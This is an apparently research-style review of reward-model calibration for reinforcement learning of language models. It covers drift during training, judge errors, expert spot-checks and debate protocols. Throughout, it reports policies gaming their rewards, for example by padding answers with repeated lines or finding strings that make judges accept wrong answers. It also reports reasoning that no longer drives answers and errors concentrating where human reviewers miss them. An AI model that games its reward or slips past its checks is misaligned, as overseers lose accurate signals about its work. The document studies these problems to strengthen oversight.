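The policies trained on the standard process reward model and on PQM hacked their rewards, but the policy trained on the conditional reward model did not. The first two filled their responses with repeated lines, such as "Sum of the first 9 terms", and their accuracy fell as the reward rose. The AIME scores are too noisy to rely on, since 43.3% is 13 of 30 problems with one attempt at each, and adding the answer key apparently lowered the score by three problems. The pattern on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench is more convincing, though Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

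Some of this advantage comes from the sign of the reward rather than from calibration. A standard process reward model gives each step a positive score, so if training adds the scores up, one more harmless step raises the total. The reward $\log(1-h_t)$ is never positive, so an extra step cannot raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the logarithm mattered. They trained one policy with the same conditional reward model but a reward of $1-h_t$ per step, and two others on the logarithms of the standard model's and PQM's scores. All three policies reached only 71.4% on MATH-500, and their responses became very short.

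The result for $1-h_t$ seems to be the closest anyone has come to changing only the scale of one reward model's scores on a reasoning task. Single steps rank in the same order under $1-h_t$ and its logarithm, but whole solutions may not, because summing logarithms ranks solutions by the product of their step scores. Two steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.81 and a sum of 1.8, while four steps at 0.7 have a product of 0.24 and a sum of 2.8. The second solution is probably wrong, yet it ranks higher by the sum. The change therefore altered the ranking of solutions as well as the scale, so the drop of 6.4 points doesn't measure the value of calibration.

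The failure of the standard model's logarithms is more informative. Its step scores aren't conditional on one another, so multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly. If each of five steps gets 0.6 because the whole solution has a 60% chance of being correct, the product is 0.08. A shorter response has fewer scores to multiply, which probably explains why the policy learned to write so little. A reward that combines several scores as probabilities needs those scores to be the right probabilities. This is a better argument for calibrating step scores than for calibrating the scores of finished answers.

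### Other runs from 2026

No published run appears to vary calibration alone, but several come close. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, replace a judge's single score with an interval. A method called conformal calibration sets the width from the judge's past errors on labelled responses, so that the interval contains the true reward at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time on average. They also reweight the past errors as the policy's responses change. When two responses are compared, wide intervals reduce the weight of the comparison:

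$$A_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{w_i+w_j+\lambda}\,(m_i-m_j),$$

where $m$ is an interval's midpoint, $w$ is half its width and $\lambda$ is a constant. If all the intervals have zero width, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage.

In Lee and colleagues' example, three responses have intervals with midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first interval is the widest. Dr. GRPO would give the middle response an advantage of −0.007. Their method gives less weight to the comparison with the uncertain first response, which raises the middle response's advantage to +0.002, so training slightly encourages it. On reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy was 5.2% higher in relative terms than with the best competing method that also used few labels, and 7.0% higher on unfamiliar types of problem. Lee and colleagues changed both the calibration and the way rewards enter the update, so this overall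 comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" in another sense. They score the same group of responses twice with the same grader, measure how much the advantages change, and leave out groups where the second scoring might reverse the update. This protects the policy from randomness in the grader's scores, but it wouldn't detect a grader that consistently overrates padded answers.

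Some evidence points against calibration. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the order of a reward model's scores and discards their size. The best response in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. With the same reward model, policies trained this way earned higher rewards than GRPO's on summarisation and chat, and another language model usually chose their outputs over GRPO's.

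These tasks have no answer key, and the reward model's scores were not calibrated, so replacing them with rankings discarded less useful information. The method also takes larger steps than GRPO, which may account for some of the faster progress. In a group of eight, its average squared advantage is 1.71, while GRPO's is always 1. Choi and colleagues show that rankings can be enough for useful training, but they didn't test rankings against calibrated scores.

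*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) uses a design that suits this question, but in a different setting, where one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. It applies several order-preserving transformations to one critic's scores before GRPO. According to the paper, replacing scores with ranks weakens the information in the critic's margins, and steep transformations magnify spurious high scores. Nobody seems to have applied such transformations to a calibrated reward model's scores on a task with an answer key.

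### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs one reward model, a set of problems with an answer key, and several versions of the same scores. The first version is calibrated on the policy's own responses and refit as the policy changes. A Platt fit may be too rigid. Isotonic regression, which Park and colleagues used as a baseline for process reward models, can fit any non-decreasing curve, but it creates ties that one would have to break to keep the original order. The other versions distort the calibrated scores without changing their order.

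Four responses have calibrated scores $r$ of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which we distort in three ways. The squeezed version is $0.5+0.5r$, the strict version is $r^3$ and the lenient version is $1-(1-r)^3$.

| Version | Scores | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | +1.46, +0.37, −0.73, −1.10 | +0.40, +0.10, −0.20, −0.30 |
| Squeezed | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60 | +1.46, +0.37, −0.73, −1.10 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.10, −0.15 |
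| Strict | 0.73, 0.22, 0.03, 0.01 | +1.66, −0.10, −0.75, −0.81 | +0.48, −0.03, −0.22, −0.24 |
| Lenient | 1.00, 0.94, 0.66, 0.49 | +1.10, +0.80, −0.54, −1.36 | +0.23, +0.17, −0.11, −0.28 |

If these four scores are equally common, the three distorted versions have calibration errors of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27. AUC and best-of-$n$ results are the same in every row. But depending on the version, training mildly encourages, discourages or strongly encourages the response with a 60% chance of being correct.

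Each version needs training runs with and without division by the standard deviation. With the division, the squeezed version should match the calibrated one exactly, so comparing the two is a useful check on the software. The reward model has to give graded scores, not just two values.

The number of seeds matters more than most papers allow for. Agnihotri and Kapoor say they need three seeds per version. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across runs, three seeds give the difference between two versions a standard error of 0.82 points, and a true difference of 1.3 points would usually go undetected. Ten seeds would reduce the standard error to 0.45 points. Each run should also record whether each response matches the answer key, without using this in the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, and should continue well past 100 updates so that over-optimisation has time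 to appear.

If calibration matters in its own right, the calibrated version should outperform both the strict and lenient versions. Its lead should be largest without the division, because the size of each gap then affects the policy.

If ranking and spread are what matter, the versions should lead to similar final performance under GRPO. Without the division, they should differ mainly in how fast they train the policy, with higher-variance versions training it faster. The variances for the four responses above are 0.085 for the strict version, 0.075 for the calibrated one, 0.043 for the lenient one and 0.019 for the squeezed one. The strict version would then train the policy fastest despite its poor calibration, and adjusting the learning rate should remove most of the differences.

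Those who worry about exploitable errors would expect every version to fail eventually, because the same wrong answers get the top scores in all of them. They would also expect the lenient version to fail before the strict one, because a trick with a calibrated score of 0.6 gets 94% of the reward of an answer scored 0.9 under the lenient version, but only 30% under the strict one. The two versions have nearly the same calibration error, so a clear difference in their results would show that the direction of the error matters more than its size.

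For short runs under GRPO, I expect the ranking prediction to be the most accurate. RLCDR and the more successful verifier in Shum and colleagues' study both ranked responses better than the alternatives they were compared with, so better ranking could explain their results. The poor calibration of Arunkumar and colleagues' outdated verifier also did little harm. Long runs are much harder to predict from the published evidence.

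A null result would not rule out every benefit of calibration, because these distortions test only the scale of the scores. Calibrating padded and ordinary answers separately would change how they rank against each other, and therefore which answers the policy learns to produce. Testing this would require comparing a reward model calibrated on all responses together with the same model calibrated separately on groups of responses that the policy can easily learn to switch between.

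## Does a reward stay calibrated while the policy changes?

A developer calibrates a reward model on one set of responses and then trains a policy that writes different ones. The scores can become miscalibrated because the policy's accuracy has changed, even if the reward model still tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before. This can also happen because the policy has started to write answers that the reward model misjudges. A change in accuracy is easy to correct and does little harm to training. New kinds of answer are a much bigger problem, and most of the evidence about them comes from short training runs or from outside reinforcement learning.

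### When only the accuracy changes

The earlier checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. If the policy is right half the time, 88.9% of the accepted answers are correct. If the policy is right a tenth of the time, only 47.1% are, even though the checker hasn't changed. There are now nine wrong answers for every correct one, so 10% of the wrong answers is more than 80% of the correct ones.

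| Policy's accuracy | Answers accepted | Average of scores fitted at 50% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.70 |

The last column shows what happens if a developer fits the scores only once, at 50% accuracy. Every accepted answer keeps a score of 0.889, and every rejected answer keeps a score of 0.182. These scores are too high on harder problems and too low if training raises accuracy to 90%.

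Bayes' rule can correct the reward for a change in the policy's accuracy. The checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by eight. At 50% accuracy, the odds rise from 1 to 8, which is a probability of 0.889. At 10% accuracy, they rise from 1/9 to 8/9, which is a probability of 0.471. In a Platt fit, the drop from 50% to 10% accuracy only lowers $b$, by log 9 or about 2.2. The developer may not need new labels to make this correction, because the policy's accuracy $p$ can be estimated from the share of answers the checker accepts, which is $0.1+0.7p$. An acceptance rate of 17%, for example, implies an accuracy of 10%.

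Scores that are out of date in this way still rank answers as before, and under Dr. GRPO the gap between an acceptance and a rejection stays at 0.71. But the scores become unreliable as probabilities, which affects uses such as estimating accuracy without an answer key or setting a threshold for skipping hopeless prompts.

### When the policy writes new kinds of answers

The correction depends on the checker's error rates staying the same. Suppose the policy is still right half the time, but its wrong answers now take a form that the checker accepts 50% of the time. Then only 61.5% of accepted answers are right.

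The acceptance rate has risen from 45% to 65%, which under the formula above would imply a rise in accuracy from 50% to 79%. A developer who trusted that estimate would raise the score of an accepted answer from 0.889 to 0.967, when the right value is 0.615. Without labels, the developer cannot tell whether the policy has improved or is just getting more wrong answers accepted.

Gupta and Joshi think error rates measured on fixed sets of outputs may understate how often a policy produces false positives that it can exploit.

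### A frozen fit over 100 updates

The most direct evidence comes from RLCDR, the judge with a calibrated readout. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted its two Platt parameters on answers from four other language models and then froze them. As the policy trained, they recorded whether each of its 25,600 responses matched the answer key. On those responses, RLCDR had a calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the softmax judge.

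RLCDR's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 updates, while the softmax judge's average score was 0.09 to 0.13 below. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between these averages and the true accuracy, so a general underestimate probably accounts for most of the error in both judges. Only 36% of the answers used for the fit were correct, while the policy could already solve 72% of MATH-500 before training, which would explain why both judges scored too low.

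By the same reasoning, scores should be too high on hard problems, where RLCDR gave an average probability of 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were right. A drop in accuracy from 36% to 17% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.36. If every correct answer scored 0.63 and every wrong one 0.21, as in the previous section's rough check, multiplying the odds for each score by 0.36 would lower the average to 0.14. The drop in accuracy is therefore more than enough to explain the overestimate, without supposing that the policy had learned to fool the judge.

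Other measurements from the hard-problem run support this. The judge scored 9% to 10% of wrong answers above 0.5 throughout training. Longer wrong answers tended to get lower rewards, so padding did not increase the reward. However, the judge missed 35% of correct answers. Since the policy answered only 17% of problems correctly, these rates mean that about 58% of the answers the judge labeled correct were right.

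This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The main run raised accuracy by less than five points over 100 updates, and the hard-problem run lasted only 50 updates. The policy barely changed, so it was unlikely to start producing answers that the judge scores incorrectly.

### From mathematics to other subjects

A change of subject is a much harder test of a frozen fit. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the fit from mathematics to four other kinds of task, using 1,024 answers for each. The table gives calibration errors before and after the fit, and the accuracy of answers that RLCDR scored above 0.9 before the fit.

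| Task | RLCDR, raw | RLCDR, mathematics fit | Softmax, raw | Softmax, mathematics fit | Correct when RLCDR's raw score is above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 | 87% |
| College-level questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 | 91% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 76% |
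| Short programs (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 | 74% |

The fit helped RLCDR on every task but hurt the softmax judge on every task except mathematics. The softmax judge's fit also compresses its scores, and the right amount of compression evidently varies by subject.

Code is the worst case. RLCDR gave 487 of the 1,024 programs a raw score above 0.9, and about a quarter of those were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute these errors to the judge reading each program without running it, so it can't detect the unusual input that makes the program fail.

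Refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but it changed only the level of the scores. The refit judge gives lower scores to all the programs it had rated highest, and those scores still don't separate the quarter that are broken from the rest. A policy trained on code would get nearly the same reward for a program that only looks right as for one that works, though nobody has yet run that training.

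### Scores for unfinished solutions

For a process reward model, the correct score for a partial solution depends on the policy. As the policy improves, it becomes more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly, so the score should rise.

To measure how much this matters, Park and colleagues had six language models continue partial solutions. They compared the models' success rates with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that isn't told which model will continue the solution. The reward model usually overestimated the chance of success. The table shows its calibration errors for three of the six models, before and after a correction that Park and colleagues propose.

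| Model that continues the solution | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Park and colleagues say that the overestimates are worse for weaker models. That holds on MATH-500, but on the competition problems the strongest model in the table has the largest error. Llama's error of 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because the model solves only 0.4% of the competition problems, and a score near zero for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated.

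To recalibrate the reward model, Park and colleagues start with 500 training questions. The language model writes solutions, then restarts several times from each intermediate step, and the share of restarts that succeed is the training target. They replace the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The loss for the 10% quantile penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an equal underestimate, so that estimate is conservative by design.

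They use the cautious estimate to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes

$$n=\frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up, which is 7 for $p=0.5$ and 44 for $p=0.1$. With the original scores, the method allowed Llama about one attempt per MATH-500 question, and accuracy was 22.8%. With the repaired scores it used 64% of a budget of 64 attempts and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from using all of them.

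This method learns each quantile separately, so the predicted 90% point can end up below the 80% point. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) instead learn one function that takes a quantile level and the reward model's internal state and returns a chance of success. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. For a single number, the optimal mapping preserves order, so higher quantiles always get higher values.

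In their tests with the same process reward model, this method cut calibration error by an average of 70% on MATH-500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their version of quantile regression. The MATH-500 figures include questions from the training split, so the AIME figures are the better test. On AIME, the error was still 0.30 or more for five of the six language models. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald acknowledge that the method is sensitive to differences between training and test problems and can't fix a reward model that ranks solutions badly.

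Both groups tested their methods on selecting answers from a fixed language model. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the chance of success that the reward model is supposed to predict. The existing labels come from an earlier policy, and collecting new ones means restarting many solutions from many points.

### Better policies make mistakes that are harder to spot

Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged each other's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B's true-negative rate, the share of wrong responses it rejects, was 68% on mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Almost every other judge also rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as the model writing them got stronger.

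Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Judges also have trouble with hard questions because they tend to solve the question themselves and compare answers. On the hard set, the judge had made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution.

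The usable signal, $J$, can't exceed the true-negative rate, so for Qwen3-32B's solutions it was at most 0.17.

Calibration error could easily miss this decline. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution. If a weak policy is right half the time and the judge accepts 32% of its wrong solutions, 76% of accepted solutions are right. If a stronger policy is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its wrong solutions, 83% of accepted solutions are right. A score of 0.76 for acceptance is then slightly too low and looks harmlessly cautious, even though acceptance now raises the chance that a solution is right by 3 points rather than 26.

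Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. The decline might be slower for a policy in training, because 100 updates change it far less than switching from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B does. It could also be faster, because training selects for whatever the judge accepts.

### Wrong credits under a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual policies through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using one of two language-model judges to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 82% of criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

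Every 25 updates, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had just begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Medicine, wrong share of new credits | Science, wrong share of new credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

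Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The share could have risen even if the judge's error rate stayed the same. As a policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, genuine new credits become rare, so a constant number of false ones makes up more of the total, which is the base-rate effect again. Random changes of verdict between checkpoints would also count as new credits. The falling HealthBench score is therefore stronger evidence that training was doing harm.

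Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36%), read unstated content into an answer (35%), or matched the topic but not the exact claim (29%). This mix hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. At least here, training led to more of the errors the judge was already making rather than new kinds, so a careful look at the judge's early mistakes would have revealed what training was going to amplify.

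### Fresh labels at intervals

The easiest remedy is to periodically label some of the current policy's responses and refit the scores. Measuring the average gap between score and accuracy takes few labels, because the gap's standard error is roughly √(Brier score / number of labels). With RLCDR's Brier score of 0.077, 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.028, which is small enough to detect an overestimate of 0.11 like the one on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose a refit for those problems but haven't yet tried it.

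A refit wouldn't stop the padding in the earlier example, though. Once half the answers are padded, a refit should lower the scores of 0.8 to 0.42. Padded answers would then score 0.42 and ordinary ones would average 0.31, so training would still reward padding, but more slowly. The labels help more if the developer uses them to check particular features, or looks closely at the highest-scoring answers, where an exploit would show up first.

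Which problems get true labels also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe training that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates, while the reward kept rising. In another study of such training, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

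*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that a margin of error from held-out data is valid only if later data come from the same source. Training against the verifier breaks this condition, so a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training. Methods that keep updating the margin can restore the stated error rate in the long run, but they don't guarantee it over the next hundred updates, and a policy may collapse within that time.

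### Retraining the reward model alongside the policy

If the reward model has stopped ranking answers correctly, the developer has to change the model itself, not just the scale of its scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that trains its process reward model at every update, using a cross-entropy loss on the correctness of the latest batch of responses. Gupta and Joshi report that a version of the reward model trained once and then frozen lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. PRIME gets its correctness labels from an answer key, so it doesn't solve the problem for tasks without one.

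A developer without an answer key could have the reward model label its own training data. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using image generators that judge their own pictures. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between a frozen judge's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. They then retrained the judge every 2,000 training steps on current images that it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

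Independent scores worked much better. Chen and Pan's full method sent one image in 16 to outside judges and produced better generators than having outside judges score every image. The method also changed how the internal judge scored images, so the improvement can't be attributed to the outside scores alone. A reward model for reasoning may behave differently, but it too will label a flawed answer as good if it can't detect the flaw.

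Developers can also train a judge on known exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses those errors had caused did not recur. A new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. Retraining removes known exploits, but a longer run gives the policy more time to find others.

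### Knowing when to stop

The training reward does not indicate when a run should end. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, even in the two runs where the panel's scores had peaked long before. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a learned process reward also kept rising on validation data while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

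Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. They call this difference the self-internalization gap. If it is small, the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 updates of the panel's peak.

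This signal is useful where labels are expensive, but the evidence for it comes from four runs with one size of policy, and it depends on the policy understanding the rubric. It also has no obvious counterpart for mathematics problems, where showing the policy the criteria would mean little more than asking for a correct answer. Checking against a small set of trusted labels is a more general test. The developer can stop training, or retrain the reward model, when the reward keeps rising but accuracy on the labelled responses doesn't.

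Stopping early gives up further improvement if the reward model is still good. On hard problems, all of RLCDR's improvement on MATH-500 came in the second half of a 50-update run, and training accuracy was still rising at the end.

### What a longer test would have to show

A longer test should continue until the policy has changed substantially, and ideally until its true accuracy stops rising. It should compare three reward models: one that is frozen, one whose scores are regularly refitted, and one that is retrained. The last two should get the same number of new labels. If refitting does as well as retraining, the main problem was the policy's changing accuracy. If only retraining helps, the policy had started producing answers that the original reward model couldn't judge.

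Wan and colleagues recommend measuring a verifier's error on responses from both the first and the last checkpoint, using the same labelling procedure. A calibration test should also separate error caused by a change in the policy's accuracy from error with other causes. To do this, one can shift the log-odds of all the final scores by a single constant so that their average matches the policy's accuracy. Any calibration error that remains, beyond what was there at the start, must come from something other than a change in accuracy. False positives, false negatives and the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers should be reported separately, because an average over 25,600 responses can hide a few hundred highly rewarded mistakes.

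When there is no answer key, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last checkpoints with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If the training reward rises by 0.30 and the panel's score rises by 0.12, only 40% of the gain appears in the panel's score. The panel may make the same errors as the training verifier, so even 100% wouldn't prove that the gain was real.

The most important number to track is AUC within each prompt. If it holds steady while calibration error grows, refitting the score scale on occasional new labels is enough. If it falls, the reward model is getting worse at separating the policy's good answers from its bad ones, and rescaling its scores won't fix this.

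## Do calibrated rewards make oversight safer?

A policy can become more accurate without becoming safer. Overseers also need to notice when the reward is wrong, avoid training in bad habits, and catch rare errors that would do serious damage. Calibrated scores help them notice wrong rewards by showing where an expert's time is best spent. The scores offer much less protection when the labels themselves miss something, or when one error matters far more than the average error.

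### Where to spend a hundred checks

Suppose a reward model has scored 1,000 answers and an expert has time to check 100 of them. The developer accepts answers that score at least 0.5 and rejects the rest, unless the expert overrules the score. If the scores are calibrated, the developer can use them to calculate the expected number of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected.

| Score | Answers | Verdict without a check | Expected mistakes | Mistakes corrected by 100 checks in this group |
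| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 500 | accept | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 300 | accept | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | accept | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | reject | 10 | 10 |

Checking 100 answers at random would correct 13 of the 130 expected mistakes, while checking the 100 answers scored 0.5 would correct 50. The developer also knows that about 80 mistakes would then remain, and that checking one more answer, scored 0.8, would correct 0.2 of a mistake on average. The developer can use these estimates to decide whether to pay for another hour of the expert's time.

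Ranking alone can't identify which group the expert should check. Suppose another reward model puts the four groups in the same order but scores them 0.99, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4. Its AUC and verdicts are the same, but the group at 0.4 now looks the most uncertain, so the expert checks that one and corrects only 10 mistakes, fewer than by checking at random. Calibration matters more for choosing what to check than it seems to for training the policy.

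The plan fails for wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. The 500 answers scored 0.98 include ten wrong ones, and the expert checks none of them. If all ten use a trick that the policy can learn, training might spread it to 100 of the 500, and the expert would still be checking the answers scored 0.5.

Moving 20 of the 100 checks to a random sample of the top group would give a 34% chance of catching at least one of the original ten, and a 99% chance once the trick had spread to 100 answers. The change is worth making because finding one learnable trick can save a training run, even though, based on the scores, it gives up ten expected corrections and gains only 0.4.

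There is also reason to expect errors in the top group. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about agents that do alignment research, but it should also hold for a policy trained against a reward model, because the mistakes that remain after training are the ones that score well.

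### Right answers with unused reasoning

A reward model is calibrated to a particular kind of label, which on reasoning tasks is usually whether the final answer is correct. Overseers often also want to read the policy's written reasoning to look for mistakes or cheating. Reading it is useful only if the answer depends on the reasoning and the reasoning is complete enough to follow.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both properties. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure of causal importance is

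$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to reason. To test completeness, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

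They then trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle tasks, using a rule to score each final answer. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures increased reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The reward in these runs came from exact rules, so it had no calibration error to correct. The results also aren't evidence of deception. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model probably didn't need the reasoning. But someone reading that reasoning would learn little about how the model reached its answers.

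Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is a short round of supervised training on good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. The other is to add the two measures to the reward, which improved both measures and kept accuracy at the level of ordinary training. Both remedies train the policy on the reasoning itself, which a better calibrated score for the final answer would not do.

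### A debate built on probabilities

Some answers are too hard for people to judge directly, such as a claim that a large change to a program is correct. One proposal is debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges only the small point they end up disputing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version in which the attacker's only job is to give good probabilities.

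Their protocol addresses a weakness of earlier debate protocols. Suppose the defender claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The defender divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, and there is no known fast way to do that. In the earlier protocols, the attacker has to pick out the false claim and usually picks the wrong one.

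In the new protocol, the attacker, called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one is false. The defender, called the prover, then has to choose a claim and bet that its probability is too high or too low. A bet that 0.9 is too low wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it earns

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

on average. The estimator never has to find the flaw. Its probabilities only have to be right on average wherever the prover chooses to look.

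Outcome indistinguishability requires an estimator to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. It is closely related to multicalibration and much stronger than ordinary calibration, which compares errors only among answers with the same score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can achieve it. A score that treated padded and careful answers alike would fail this requirement if the prover could tell them apart.

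The debaters split the chosen claim again, and so on for $d$ rounds, until a person can judge what is left. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average for nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and $\eta$ is an error that more computation can shrink. A prover therefore has to answer correctly almost always to earn as much as an honest one.

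The number $\rho$ measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those findings must be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step makes the conclusion certain to be wrong if the errors never coincide, so $\rho=100$.

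An honest prover that has only fragile arguments loses. The protocol therefore suits questions that depend on a weight of evidence better than it suits long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant for those proofs. Fragile arguments also weaken the training signal. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, training needs on the order of $4^5$ (about a thousand) debates to get a useful signal.

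The guarantees assume that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its honest argument, that training finds the equilibrium of the game, and that the person judges the last step correctly. The work is purely mathematical so far, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because of an error in the main theorem. Bowkis and colleagues also note that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as ten studies that share one faulty dataset and so shouldn't count as ten independent results.

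### When the people are wrong

In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, Irving (2025) asks how a human judge's mistakes affect a debate. Unlike random mistakes, systematic ones don't average out over many questions.

A reward model calibrated to human verdicts reproduces the graders' systematic mistakes. If graders accept 80% of the proofs that contain a certain subtle flaw, the calibrated score for such a proof is 0.8, even though all such proofs are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect many tasks in alignment research to have no clear criteria and to be subject to systematically flawed human judgement. AI agents could then produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without any intent to deceive.

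Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. To protect against these errors, the attacking debater may overrule the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defending debater wins only when it has an argument that holds up under any such set of mistakes.

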